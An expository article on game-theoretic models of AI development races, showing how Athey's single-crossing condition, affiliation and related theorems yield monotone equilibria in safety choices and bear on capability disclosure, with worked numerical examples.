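# Monotone equilibria in AI races where developers know their own capability but not their rivals'

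## A race in which each developer knows only its own capability

In game theory, an AI race is a contest in which several developers, which may be companies or states, try to build a powerful technology first, and each can gain ground by taking fewer precautions. Game theorists use models of these races to study how much safety each developer will give up when it expects the others to face the same temptation.

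In the simplest models, every developer knows how strong its rivals are. Real developers know less, because the systems that AI companies deploy are public but their internal systems are often private, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each developer therefore has to decide how careful to be while guessing how strong its rivals are. Economists call this a game of incomplete information.

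Such games are hard to solve in general, because one developer's best choice depends on what its rival would do at every possible level of capability. They are much easier to solve when more capable developers always choose at least as much of something, such as precaution, as less capable ones do. *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games* (Athey, 2001) gives a general condition under which an equilibrium with this ordering exists. The ordering matters when deciding whether developers should have to publish what their systems can do. How much it matters is less clear, because that decision also depends on how decisive a small lead is, how much the rivals mind losing to one another, and who receives the information.

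### The rules of the race

The running example is a race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Each of n developers has a capability x, its ability to build the technology, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and a maximum μ. Each developer then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest score, b = x − s, builds the technology.

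The winner's technology works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone. The losers' precautions do not affect this risk. A developer's payoff is 1 if it wins and its technology works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's technology works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a developer does not care who builds the technology so long as it works, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

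For two developers, i and j, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, write the expected payoff of i as

s_i × Pr(i wins) + (1 − e) × s_j × Pr(j wins).

Suppose that enmity is 0.5, that the first developer has capability 0.8 and safety 0.5, and that the second has capability 0.6 and safety 0.2. Their scores are 0.3 and 0.4, so the weaker developer wins, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. The winner's expected payoff is 0.2 and the loser's is 0.1. If the stronger developer had cut its safety to 0.39, it would have won with a score of 0.41 and an expected payoff of 0.39, and the chance of disaster would have been 61 per cent. Cutting safety benefits the stronger developer here, and as long as the rival does not respond, it also makes the outcome safer by keeping a more reckless developer from winning. But the rival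 has the same reason to cut its own safety in response.

The larger the maximum capability μ, the less recklessness affects who wins. A developer that drops every precaution adds at most one point to its score. If μ is 10, one point is a tenth of the range of capability and will seldom change the winner. If μ is 0.5, one point outweighs any possible difference in capability.

In this version of the race the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues study two states and instead let state i win with probability exp(m·b_i) / [exp(m·b_i) + exp(m·b_j)], where b_i and b_j are the states' scores and m is decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 in score wins about 62 per cent of the time when m is 5 and over 99 per cent of the time when m is 50. As m grows without limit, their race approaches the original one.

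Both versions are static, with capability fixed and each developer choosing its safety level once, without seeing its rivals' choices. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend fixing capability by arguing that such races are usually too short for a state to expand its budget much. The assumption therefore fits the short final stage of a race better than a decade of investment.

### Who knows what

Armstrong and colleagues solve the race under three information regimes and leave the other rules alone.

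Under *no information*, nobody knows any developer's capability, including their own. Its proponents admit that this looks odd, but they thought it close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but had little idea how hard AI would be or which route would lead there. Under *private information*, each developer knows its own capability but only the distribution of everyone else's. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which the state ran in closed cities that most maps did not show. Under *public information*, every developer knows every capability. Their example is the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953, though they add that good enough espionage would have the same effect.

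The information regime determines what a developer's choice of safety level can depend on. With no information, the developer can only pick a single level. With private information, it can pick a different level for each capability it might have, and with public information, it can pick a different level for each combination of its own capability and its rivals'.

### Strategies and equilibrium

A developer's *type* is what it privately knows before it acts. In the running example with private information, the type is the developer's capability, while in other models it is the developer's estimate of how dangerous the technology is. A *strategy* is a rule that assigns an action to every type the developer might have.

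Suppose there are two developers, μ = 1, and one developer chooses safety 0 whatever its capability. Its score equals its capability, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The other developer, with capability x and safety s, wins with probability x − s. If it loses, disaster is certain and it gets nothing, so its expected payoff is s(x − s). This payoff is highest when s is half of x, which means safety of 0.25 if x is 0.5 and 0.45 if x is 0.9.

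This pair of rules is not an equilibrium, because the careless developer gets nothing whenever it wins and would do better by taking some precautions. A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no type of any developer could do better by acting differently, given the others' strategies and its beliefs about their types. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real developers might reach such an equilibrium gradually, each reducing its safety slightly in response to the others until none gains by reducing it further.

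A strategy is *pure* if each type takes one action, and *mixed* if some types choose at random with fixed odds. Some games have only mixed equilibria. The textbook case is matching pennies, in which one player wants their actions to match and the other wants them to differ, so any predictable choice loses. Adding private information does not always produce a pure equilibrium. Athey cites a version of matching pennies, due to Radner and Rosenthal, in which the players have correlated types and no pure equilibrium exists.

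In a mixed equilibrium, a developer randomises only between actions that serve it equally well, so two laboratories of identical capability may behave quite differently by chance. This makes it harder to learn about developers from the model. In a pure equilibrium, a developer's capability, or type, determines its action. Modellers usually also hope for a *monotone* strategy, under which a higher type never chooses a lower action.

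In the running example, the equilibrium under private information is monotone in this sense. Safety rises with capability, so the model predicts that weak developers cut corners. An observer can also infer capability from safety. If a developer follows the rule "safety is half my capability", a safety level of 0.3 reveals a capability of 0.6. If the rule instead sets safety to 0.2 for capabilities below 0.5 and to 0.7 for those above, an observer learns only whether the developer's capability is above or below 0.5. Athey points out that monotone equilibria can have empirical implications that mixed or non-monotone ones lack. Her example is an industry in which the firm with lower costs should have the larger market share.

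### Complements, substitutes and supermodularity

Actions are *strategic complements* if a rival's higher action makes one's own higher action more attractive, and *strategic substitutes* if it makes it less attractive. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supplies a convenient case of complements. Two players each develop either safely or unsafely throughout. If unsafe development carries a 70 per cent risk of disaster, the formulas in that study give a player these payoffs:

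| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice safe | 59.0 | 5.4 |
| Own choice unsafe | 36.5 | 20.4 |

A player gains 22.5 by choosing safe over unsafe development if its rival is safe, and loses 15 if its rival is unsafe. So there is one equilibrium in which both are safe and another in which both are unsafe, and this holds for any risk between about 51.5 and 92.1 per cent. Below that range, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. Safety levels are complements at every positive risk in this game, so complementarity alone is not enough to make players choose safety.

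In the running example, safety choices can be substitutes, meaning that more caution by the leader makes caution less attractive to the laggard. Let enmity be 1 and let both capabilities be public, 0.9 for the leader and 0.5 for the laggard. The leader chooses between safety levels of 0.4 and 0.8, and the laggard between 0.1 and 0.5. If the leader chooses 0.4, its score of 0.5 beats either score the laggard can get, so the laggard loses nothing by being careful. If the leader chooses 0.8, its score drops to 0.1. The laggard can then win by cutting its safety to 0.1, which is worth 0.1 to it, while staying careful is worth nothing.

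The leader's incentives are the reverse of the laggard's. Raising its safety level from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the leader's payoff by 0.4 if the laggard is reckless and raises it by 0.4 if the laggard is careful. Safety levels are therefore complements for the leader and substitutes for the laggard in the same race, so general claims that AI races are games of one kind or the other deserve some suspicion.

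*Supermodularity* generalises the idea of complements. A payoff is supermodular in two variables if raising one never reduces the gain from raising the other. For a smooth function, the cross-derivative is never negative. The two variables can be one's own action and a rival's, as above, or one's own action and one's own type. In the race against the careless rival, the payoff was s(x − s), whose cross-derivative in s and x is 1. Raising safety from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the payoff by 0.02 for a developer of capability 0.5 and by 0.10 for a developer of capability 0.9.

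A positive function is *log-supermodular* if its logarithm is supermodular, which means comparing ratios instead of differences. The same payoff is also log-supermodular, because the extra safety multiplies the weaker developer's payoff by 1.5 and the stronger one's by 2.25.

### Affiliated capabilities

A developer's own capability may also be evidence about its rivals'. If all of them build on the same published research and buy the same chips, a developer that finds itself strong should suspect that the others are strong as well. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, made this idea precise under the name of *affiliation*. Suppose that two developers can each have high or low capability, with these joint probabilities:

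| | Rival high | Rival low |
|---|---|---|
| Own capability high | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Own capability low | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Types are affiliated if the product of the two matching cells (high-high and low-low) is at least as large as the product of the two mixed cells. Here the products are 0.16 and 0.01, so the types are affiliated. A high-capability developer puts the chance of a high-capability rival at 80 per cent, and a low-capability developer puts it at 20 per cent. For any number of developers and any range of values, affiliation requires the joint density of the types to be log-supermodular, which is the general form of the same inequality.

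Exchanging the 0.4s and the 0.1s makes affiliation fail. The new table might describe two laboratories that hire from one small pool of researchers, so that one's strength comes at the other's expense. If all four cells hold 0.25, the types are independent and the two products are equal. Independent variables always count as affiliated, as Milgrom and Weber note. Types are independent in the running example, so a strong developer learns nothing about its rival from its own strength. It is confident because few capabilities exceed its own. Under strict affiliation, it would have more reason to fear a close race.

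### What the disclosure question asks

Suppose a government requires every developer to disclose its capability. Let D be the expected risk of disaster, which is the average of 1 − s for the winner over the random draw of capabilities. The *sign of disclosure* is the sign of the change in D when capabilities go from private to public. If it is positive, the rule makes the race more dangerous on average.

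Disclosure can raise the average risk even if it makes half of all races safer. If the risk is 40 per cent in every race under private information, and disclosure raises it to 70 per cent in the half of races where the developers turn out to be close and lowers it to 20 per cent in the other half, the average rises to 45 per cent, so the sign of the average change is positive.

The comparison also starts from private information, since no rule can make developers forget their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues say in their abstract that danger increases as teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. That claim combines the effect of learning one's own capability with the effect of then learning everyone else's, and a disclosure rule concerns only the second. Their results show that this second effect can raise or lower danger, depending on enmity and μ. Emery-Xu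 and colleagues find that its direction also depends on decisiveness.

"Disclosure" has other meanings in AI policy. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguishes openness about capabilities from openness about safety techniques, goals, source code and science, and argues that their strategic implications differ. He thinks openness about safety measures is plausibly beneficial, but worries that openness about source code, science and possibly capability could tighten the competition.

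The running example shows why these should be kept separate. A developer that reports its safety practices reveals s, its action, while a capability rule reveals x, its type. Under a strictly rising strategy, an observer can deduce x from s, but a developer that expects to be observed may well choose a different s. Publishing technical know-how changes the capabilities themselves. If a leader at 0.9 releases its methods and a laggard climbs from 0.5 to 0.8, the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1, whether or not anyone knows it. With a published test score, both developers could learn of the gap while it stays at 0.4.

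## Athey's single-crossing condition and why it gives a monotone equilibrium

Athey reduces the search for an equilibrium in monotone strategies to asking, for each developer, whether it has a monotone best reply when all its rivals use monotone strategies. If every developer does, the search can stay within monotone strategies, which are simple enough for standard fixed-point theorems to handle.

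### The condition

Take the rivals' strategies as given, and let U(a, t) be the expected payoff of a developer that has type t and takes action a, averaged over its rivals' types. The payoff has the single-crossing property if, for any action a′ above a and any type t′ above t,

U(a′, t) − U(a, t) ≥ 0 implies U(a′, t′) − U(a, t′) ≥ 0,

and if the same implication holds with > in place of ≥ on both sides. A game satisfies Athey's *single-crossing condition* if every player's expected payoff has this property whenever all its opponents use monotone strategies.

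Under the single-crossing condition, if a developer of capability 0.5 prefers high safety to low safety, a developer of capability 0.6 must prefer it too. As the type rises, the gain from the higher action can change sign only once, from negative to positive, but it does not have to grow steadily. A payoff that is supermodular in action and type always satisfies the condition, because the gain then never falls as the type rises, but some payoffs satisfy it without being supermodular.

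### A race with two safety levels

In a simpler version of the running example, two developers have enmity 1 and capabilities distributed uniformly between 0 and 3, and each chooses a safety level of either 0.9 (being careful) or 0.3 (cutting corners). A monotone strategy is then a single number, the *cutoff*. The developer cuts corners if its capability is below the cutoff and is careful if it is above.

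If the rival's cutoff is 1.2, a developer's expected payoffs are:

| Capability | Careful | Cutting corners | Gain from care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2.4 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

The gain from care falls at first, so the payoff is not supermodular in safety and capability, yet it crosses zero only once. The same is true for any other cutoff the rival might use. While a careful developer has no chance of winning, cutting corners is at least as good. Once it has some chance, extra capability adds more to the careful payoff than to the careless one. (A developer of capability exactly 0 can never win and is indifferent, but that type has probability zero.)

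The best reply to a cutoff of 1.2 is therefore a cutoff of 1.2, and the two together are an equilibrium. To find this number from scratch, let both developers use a cutoff c and consider one whose capability is exactly c. If it is careful, its score is c − 0.9. That beats only rivals of capability below c − 0.6, who cut corners and score 0.3 less than their capability. If it cuts corners, it beats everyone below c + 0.6, including the careful rivals just above the cutoff. At the cutoff the developer must be indifferent, so

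0.9 × (c − 0.6)/3 = 0.3 × (c + 0.6)/3,

which gives c = 1.2.

In this equilibrium, 40 per cent of developers cut corners. The winner has cut corners in 20 per cent of races, and the chance of disaster is 22 per cent. Monotone strategies do not guarantee that the stronger developer wins. In 4 per cent of races, a weaker developer overtakes a careful stronger one by cutting corners.

Safety choices in this race are sometimes complements and sometimes substitutes. If the rival is always careful, the developer's best cutoff is 0.3. It rises to 1.2 when the rival's cutoff is 1.2, then drops to 0.9 when the rival always cuts corners. A developer just below 1.2 is tempted to cut corners because it can then beat slightly stronger rivals that are careful, and the temptation weakens if those rivals cut corners too. Athey's condition still holds because it concerns how a developer's reply varies with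 its own type and does not restrict how the reply shifts when a rival's strategy changes.

The condition also applies only when rivals use monotone strategies. Suppose the rival is careful when its capability is below 0.2 and cuts corners otherwise. A developer of capability 0.4 then gets 0.06 from being careful and 0.04 from cutting corners, so it is careful. A developer of capability 0.7 also gets 0.06 from being careful, because no rival score lies between its score and the weaker developer's, but it gets 0.07 from cutting corners. The stronger developer therefore takes fewer precautions, and single crossing fails. Athey's theorem still holds, since it only establishes that at least one equilibrium exists in which every developer's strategy is monotone. But the condition cannot rule out other equilibria in which strategies are not monotone.

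### From jump points to a fixed point

Athey's existence proof starts with games in which each player has finitely many actions. A monotone strategy is then a step function, described almost completely by its *jump points*, the types at which it steps up. Two safety levels, as in the race above, require one jump point, and eleven require ten. The jump points don't specify what a developer does at exactly those types, but this doesn't affect its rivals' expected payoffs if the distribution of types is atomless, meaning that no single type has positive probability.

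For any lists of jump points that the rivals might use, single crossing ensures that a developer has at least one list that is a best reply. An equilibrium consists of one list for each developer, each a best reply to the others. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists if each developer's set of best replies is convex and best replies remain best replies in the limit.

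Convexity means that an average of two best replies is also a best reply. Athey averages jump points rather than actions, because the midpoint between two available safety levels may not be available. A jump point is the capability at which a strategy moves up to a higher safety level. Suppose there are three safety levels (low, medium and high) and a developer has two best replies. One moves up to medium at capability 0.2 and to high at 0.4, and the other does so at 0.6 and 0.8. Their average moves up at 0.4 and 0.6, so it prescribes medium safety at capability 0.5, where the first best reply prescribes high and the second prescribes low.

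Single crossing guarantees that medium safety is still optimal at capability 0.5. Milgrom and Shannon showed that, under this condition, if one action is optimal for some type and another is optimal for a higher type, then the larger action is optimal for the higher type and the smaller is optimal for the lower type. Medium safety is optimal at 0.3 in one best reply, and low safety is optimal at 0.5 in the other. Medium is the larger action, so it is also optimal at 0.5. Athey's proof extends this argument to every type and any finite number of actions.

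The limit requirement follows from the atomless distribution. If a rival shifts a jump point slightly, only a few of its types change their behaviour, so expected payoffs change only slightly. If a rival instead had a 30 per cent chance of having a capability of exactly 0.5, a tiny shift of the jump point past 0.5 could change its behaviour with 30 per cent probability.

This gives Theorem 1. If the types have a bounded, atomless joint density, each player has finitely many actions, and the single-crossing condition holds, then there is an equilibrium in which every player's strategy is monotone.

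Most models of AI races let safety take any value between 0 and 1, but a game that has a pure equilibrium with finitely many actions may have none with a continuum of actions. *On a private information game without pure strategy equilibria* gives a two-player game with no pure equilibrium. The game meets every hypothesis of the earlier existence theorems except that players can choose any action between −1 and 1 instead of one from a finite set. Athey reports that similar counterexamples by Khan and Sun do not satisfy the single-crossing condition.

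Her Theorem 2 extends the result to a continuum of actions by using finer and finer grids. A race with safety levels 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on has a monotone equilibrium by Theorem 1, and so does a race with levels 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. Helly's selection theorem states that any sequence of rising functions within fixed bounds has a subsequence that converges to a rising function. This can fail for strategies that aren't monotone, such as a sequence of rules that switch between care and recklessness over ever shorter ranges of capability. If payoffs are continuous in actions, the limit of the grid equilibria is also an equilibrium, because any deviation that raised a developer's payoff in the limit would also raise it on a fine enough grid, where developers are already playing best replies.

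The grids can also be used to compute equilibria. One simple procedure is to repeatedly replace each player's jump points with best replies to the previous round, but Athey notes that this need not converge, and in her numerical trials it did not appear to. It does converge in the two-level race. If both developers begin by always cutting corners, their cutoffs go from 3 to 0.9, then 1.02, then 1.09, and on towards 1.2. But proving that an equilibrium exists does not show that developers who keep adjusting to one another will reach it.

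### Ties in winner-take-all races

Theorem 2 requires continuous payoffs. A race with finite decisiveness has them, because a slightly higher score gives a slightly higher chance of winning. If the highest score always wins, a developer's payoff jumps when its score passes its rival's. With only two safety levels this jump didn't matter, because differences in capability spread the scores out and exact ties had probability zero. With a continuum of safety levels, many types of a developer might choose safety levels that give them exactly the same score.

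A *mass point* is a score that a developer chooses with positive probability. Suppose that on every grid a large share of one developer's types choose a score of 0.3, and a large share of its rival's types choose a score one step lower. The first group beats the second on every grid, but in the limit both score 0.3 and tie. The payoffs in the limit therefore differ from the limit of the payoffs on the grids, and the argument behind Theorem 2 fails. Athey cites a contest from Fullerton and McAfee that has a pure equilibrium for every finite set of actions but none on the continuum.

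Theorem 6 extends the existence result to auctions and similar contests by showing that two players cannot share a mass point, meaning a score that each chooses with positive probability. If they did, either could break the tie with a very small cut in safety. Suppose a developer of capability 0.8 chooses safety 0.5, for a score of 0.3, and that it beats its rival outright 40 per cent of the time and ties with it 20 per cent of the time. If a coin toss settles ties and enmity is 1, its expected payoff is 0.25. Cutting safety to 0.49 raises its score to 0.31, wins every tie and increases its payoff to at least 0.294. On a fine enough grid, almost all the types near a shared mass point would have the same reason to raise their scores, so there can be no shared mass point in the limit.

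This works only if the player would gain from winning. A player whose bid never wins might have chosen a score at which winning would hurt it, so it would have no reason to break a tie. Athey excludes such cases by selecting equilibria that survive when the game is changed slightly to force the lowest types to stay out, which means every score sometimes wins. She also assumes that a player's expected gain from winning does not shrink as its winning score rises. This assumption can fail if winning reveals bad news about the rivals' information.

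How far this helps with AI races depends on enmity, e. At enmity 1, a developer with capability x and score b gets x − b if it wins and nothing if it loses, just like a bidder in a first-price auction who values the prize at x and bids b. But safety cannot exceed 1, so a developer's score cannot be lower than x − 1, whereas Athey's bidders choose from a range that does not depend on their type. At lower enmity, a losing developer gets (1 − e) times the winner's safety, so its payoff depends on its rival's choice. Theorem 6 assumes that a loser's payoff does not, so an equilibrium in those races has to be established by solving for it directly.

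### A game with no pure equilibrium

Radner and Rosenthal's version of matching pennies shows what can happen when single crossing fails. Two players each choose heads or tails. If they match, player 2 pays player 1 a dollar, and otherwise neither pays. The players' types don't affect these payoffs, but they are correlated, with the pair of types distributed uniformly over all pairs between 0 and 1 in which player 1's type is no higher than player 2's.

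Tails counts as the higher action. If player 2's high types choose tails, player 1's high types want tails too. But if player 1's high types choose tails, player 2's high types want heads, so player 2's best reply falls as its type rises. Swapping the labels on player 2's actions would make its best reply rise with its type, but player 1's would then fall.

More complicated pure strategies fail too. Either player can secure an average of 50 cents by tossing a coin, so in equilibrium player 2 must be unable to predict player 1's choice better than chance. A player 2 of type t knows that player 1's type is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and t, so half of player 1's types below t must choose heads. Since this must hold for every t, half the types in every interval must choose heads, which is impossible if each type always makes the same choice.

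If the types were independent, player 1 could choose heads for the lower half of its types, and player 2 could infer nothing about that choice from its own type. More generally, Radner and Rosenthal proved in *Private Information and Pure-Strategy Equilibria* (1982) that, with finitely many players and moves, a pure equilibrium exists if each player's private information is atomless and independent of the other players' information and payoffs. AI races can easily violate the independence assumptions, since capabilities may be correlated and a rival's capability directly affects a developer's payoff by helping to decide who wins. Athey's theorem allows for both but requires single crossing.

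### Capability and caution together

A developer may have several kinds of private information, such as its capability and how much a disaster would harm it, which can represent its caution. It may also choose several precautions, such as how long to test a system before release and how closely to monitor it afterwards. *Isotone Equilibrium in Games of Incomplete Information* (McAdams, 2003) extends Athey's result to types and actions that have several parts, with finite sets of actions. In an isotone strategy, no part of the action falls when any part of the type rises.

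McAdams adds a requirement, *quasi-supermodularity*, on how a developer's own choices interact. Roughly, if more testing is worthwhile when monitoring is light, it must still be worthwhile when monitoring is heavy. This fails if good monitoring makes testing redundant. A more cautious developer might then monitor much more and test less, so its strategy would not be isotone even though it took greater care overall.

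Predictions also become weaker when types have several parts. Suppose one developer has capability 0.8 and caution 0.3, while another has capability 0.6 and caution 0.7. Neither type is higher in both parts, so either developer may take more precautions in an isotone equilibrium. "Stronger developers are safer" is then guaranteed only when the stronger developer is at least as cautious as the other.

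Reny (2011), in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, proved these results more simply and established a more general theorem. Athey and McAdams put most of their effort into proving that sets of best replies are convex, which Reny showed was unnecessary. A strategy is a best reply if it is optimal for almost every type, so a developer with two best replies can follow one for types below some threshold and the other for types above it, and the combination is still a best reply. Sliding the threshold continuously changes one strategy into the other. Reny uses this to shrink the set of monotone best replies to its largest member without leaving the set, which is all that a fixed-point theorem of Eilenberg and Montgomery requires.

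Reny's proof uses single crossing only to show that monotone best replies exist. The condition is not necessary, since his theorem also covers some games in which it fails. For smooth payoffs, he gives a practical test based on the cross-derivatives of a developer's expected payoff when its rivals play monotone strategies. If the cross-derivatives between each pair of the developer's own actions, and between each action and each part of its type, are never negative, and payoffs are continuous in all players' actions, then a monotone equilibrium exists under mild conditions on the types and actions.

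Reny also lets the modeller choose what counts as a higher type. In one of his applications, firms have private information about their costs and about demand, and he proves that there is an equilibrium that is monotone in costs but not necessarily in the information about demand. In a model of an AI race, a developer's precautions might similarly rise with its caution but follow no fixed pattern in its capability.

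### More than one equilibrium

None of these existence theorems rules out several equilibria with very different consequences. In the earlier game of safe and unsafe development, a player who chooses safety gains 22.5 if its rival is safe and loses 15 if its rival is unsafe. Suppose each developer also gets a private benefit from being safe, such as the value it places on its reputation, drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. A higher benefit always makes safety more attractive, so single crossing holds, but the game has three monotone equilibria. Every type is safe in the first, every type is unsafe in the second, and in the third only types with a benefit above a cutoff of about 0.21, roughly 39 per cent of them, are safe.

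Mason and Valentinyi (2007), in *The Existence and Uniqueness of Monotone Pure Strategy Equilibrium in Bayesian Games*, give a condition under which only one equilibrium exists. The condition is that the gain from a higher action always rises faster with the developer's own type than it can change when rivals alter their strategies. A change in the rival's cutoff then produces a smaller change in the developer's own cutoff, so repeated best replies converge to the only equilibrium, and its strategies are monotone.

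In the reputation example, raising a developer's private benefit by 1 raises its gain from safety by 1, while raising the rival's cutoff by 1 lowers that gain by 18.75. Because the rival's strategy matters far more, multiple equilibria are unsurprising. If the private benefit ranged from −20 to 20 instead, raising the rival's cutoff by 1 would change the choice of a smaller share of types and lower the gain by only about 0.94. The only equilibrium would then be for every type to choose safety. Universal unsafety would not be an equilibrium because developers with a benefit above 15 would choose safety even against an unsafe rival. This would make safety more attractive to developers with slightly smaller benefits, who would then choose it too, and so on until every type is safe.

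Correlation between types makes uniqueness harder to guarantee in this way. Mason and Valentinyi (2003), in *Independence and Heterogeneity in Games of Incomplete Information*, solve a model with a continuum of players in which a player's gain from an action is their type plus an effect that depends on how many others take it. Let k be the maximum amount by which that effect can vary. If types are independent and normally distributed, a standard deviation above about 0.4k is enough for a unique equilibrium, whether or not the actions are complements. If the correlation between types is 0.9, their condition requires about 0.82k. Uniqueness is therefore harder to guarantee when developers' capabilities all depend on the same published research.

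The condition is sufficient for a monotone equilibrium but not necessary. The two-level race violates it because the gain from care decreases as capability rises from 0.3 to 0.6, but the race still has exactly one pair of cutoffs from which neither developer would deviate, with both developers using a cutoff of 1.2.

Even if the equilibrium were unique, Athey's theorem would not determine the effect of better information. The theorem applies to each game separately, and changing what developers know creates a new game with different strategies available. The theorem may show that both games have monotone equilibria without showing which game has the safer one. For games where actions are complements, *Monotone Equilibria in Bayesian Games of Strategic Complementarities*, by Van Zandt and Vives, shows that a greatest and a least equilibrium exist and that both rise when beliefs shift upwards.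 That result does not cover the two-level race, because a developer's best cutoff there first rises and then falls as its rival cuts corners more often.

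## Which payoffs and signals satisfy the condition, and which do not

The single-crossing condition concerns expected payoffs, which depend on strategies that a modeller does not know before solving the game. Athey therefore looks for assumptions about what the modeller does specify, the payoffs and the joint distribution of types. Assumptions about both are needed, because the same correlation between capabilities can break the condition in one race but not in another with different payoffs.

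### From payoffs to expected payoffs

Athey's results rest on five facts:

- A function that is supermodular or log-supermodular in an action and a type has the single-crossing property.
- Sums of supermodular functions are supermodular, and products of log-supermodular functions are log-supermodular.
- Both properties survive if one replaces each variable with a rising function of that variable.
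- Affiliated types have a log-supermodular joint density.
- Averaging over the rivals' types preserves both properties if the types are affiliated.

Suppose a developer's payoff is supermodular in everyone's actions, and also in its own action and each developer's type. If its rivals use monotone strategies, their actions rise with their types, so higher rival types make a higher action more attractive to the developer. If types are affiliated, a developer with a higher type also expects its rivals to have higher types. Together, these effects make a higher action more attractive to a higher type, so the expected payoff is supermodular in the developer's own action and type.

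By Theorem 3, supermodular payoffs and affiliated types imply the single-crossing condition. A monotone equilibrium then exists if the action sets are finite or the payoffs are continuous. Vives had already shown that games of this kind have pure equilibria, but not that any of them is monotone.

An example is the earlier game in which safety, apart from its private benefit, gains a developer 22.5 against a safe rival and loses it 15 against an unsafe one. To keep the arithmetic short, let the benefit be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and suppose that the rival is safe only when its benefit is 1. The gain from choosing safety is then:

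| Chance that the rival has the same benefit | Developer with benefit −1 | Developer with benefit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −8.5 | 16.0 |
| 50% | 2.75 | 4.75 |
| 20% | 14.0 | −6.5 |

The payoffs are the same in all three rows. In the first two, the types are affiliated and the gain is larger for the higher type. In the last, a developer that values safety expects a rival that doesn't, so it chooses unsafe development, while a developer with the lower benefit chooses safety. Affiliation is needed because it stops beliefs about the rival from undoing the complementarity in the payoffs.

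Athey notes that a weaker condition than affiliation is enough when payoffs are supermodular. An increase in a developer's own type must not make any "upward" event about its rivals, such as some rival's capability exceeding 0.7, less likely.

### Payoffs that multiply

Many payoffs in races are products, such as the value of winning times the chance of winning, and products of supermodular functions need not be supermodular. By Theorem 4, the single-crossing condition holds for such payoffs if they are never negative and are log-supermodular in all actions and types together, and the types are affiliated. Athey's example is a price war between firms with private costs, where profit is the margin on each sale times the quantity sold.

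The race of Emery-Xu and colleagues has the same structure when enmity is 1. If we treat a developer's score b as its action, its payoff is its safety, x − b, times its chance of winning. With finite decisiveness, the chance of winning has the logit form, which Athey lists among the log-supermodular forms of demand.

When a developer of capability 0.9 cuts its safety from 0.7 to 0.6, its score rises from 0.2 to 0.3. With decisiveness at 5, this increases its payoff by about 0.034 if its rival scores 0.5, but by only about 0.008 if its rival scores 0.9. The payoff is therefore not supermodular in the two scores, and Theorem 3 does not apply. However, the payoff grows by a larger factor against the stronger rival (1.39 instead of 1.26), and Theorem 4 requires only this proportional comparison.

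The earlier problem was that a developer's range of scores depends on its capability. We can fix this here by allowing a developer to waste capability to get a lower score, and giving it a payoff of zero if it picks a score above its capability. No developer would do either, and the payoff stays log-supermodular. So this race has an equilibrium in which scores rise with capability, even if capabilities are affiliated. Safety may not rise with capability, because a stronger developer could put all its extra capability into its score.

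The result depends on treating the score as the action. If safety is the action instead, the rival's capability enters the payoff directly and works against the condition, because a stronger rival makes caution less attractive for a given level of rival safety. The result also depends on enmity being 1. At lower enmity, a developer gets something when it loses, so its payoff is a sum of two products, and sums of log-supermodular functions need not be log-supermodular.

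### Which signals are affiliated

Affiliation usually comes from a common cause. Suppose each developer's capability is the level of published research plus its own luck, and luck is independent across developers. If luck has a normal distribution, or any other distribution whose density has a concave logarithm, the capabilities are affiliated. This is because each developer's density is log-supermodular in its capability and the level of research, and multiplying these densities and averaging over the level of research preserves log-supermodularity. Noisy estimates of a shared danger are also affiliated if the noise meets the same conditions as luck.

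Capabilities can be positively correlated without satisfying the condition. Suppose a developer's capability is the level of published research, which is 0 or 1, plus luck, in the form of an in-house breakthrough that adds 0 or 3. The possible capabilities are then 0, 1, 3 and 4. A developer at 1 knows that published research is at 1, while a developer at 3 knows that published research is at 0 and that it has had a breakthrough. The more capable developer therefore expects weaker rivals, even though capabilities are positively correlated overall. Such breakthroughs are plausible in AI, so a modeller who assumes affiliation should specify the kind of luck involved.

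### When one developer's effort replaces another's

Theorem 3 requires complements, but Athey points out that it can also cover two-player games with strategic substitutes if we reverse the order of one player's actions. Suppose that two developers each decide whether to run a safety research programme whose results both can use. The results are worth 10 to each developer, and the programme costs a strong developer 3 and a weak one 6. Each has less reason to run the programme if the other does, so the actions are substitutes. If we treat running it as the first developer's higher action and not running it as the second's, each has more reason to take its higher action when the other does, so the relabelled actions are complements.

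With private information, this repair restricts how the developers' capabilities can be correlated. The second developer is keener to run the programme when it is strong, so it is keener on its new "higher" action when it is weak. Keeping its payoff supermodular in its own action and type therefore requires reversing its types as well, so that weaker types count as higher. Theorem 3 then requires the first developer's strength to be affiliated with the second developer's *weakness*. Independent capabilities satisfy this, but positively correlated ones do not.

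Single crossing can fail when developers' capabilities are correlated. Suppose that the rival runs the programme exactly when it is strong. If capabilities are independent and each developer is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong developer gains 2 by running the programme and a weak one loses 1, as single crossing requires. If the two developers instead have the same capability 80 per cent of the time, a strong developer would lose 1 by running the programme because it expects its rival to run it, while a weak developer would gain 2 because it expects its rival not to.

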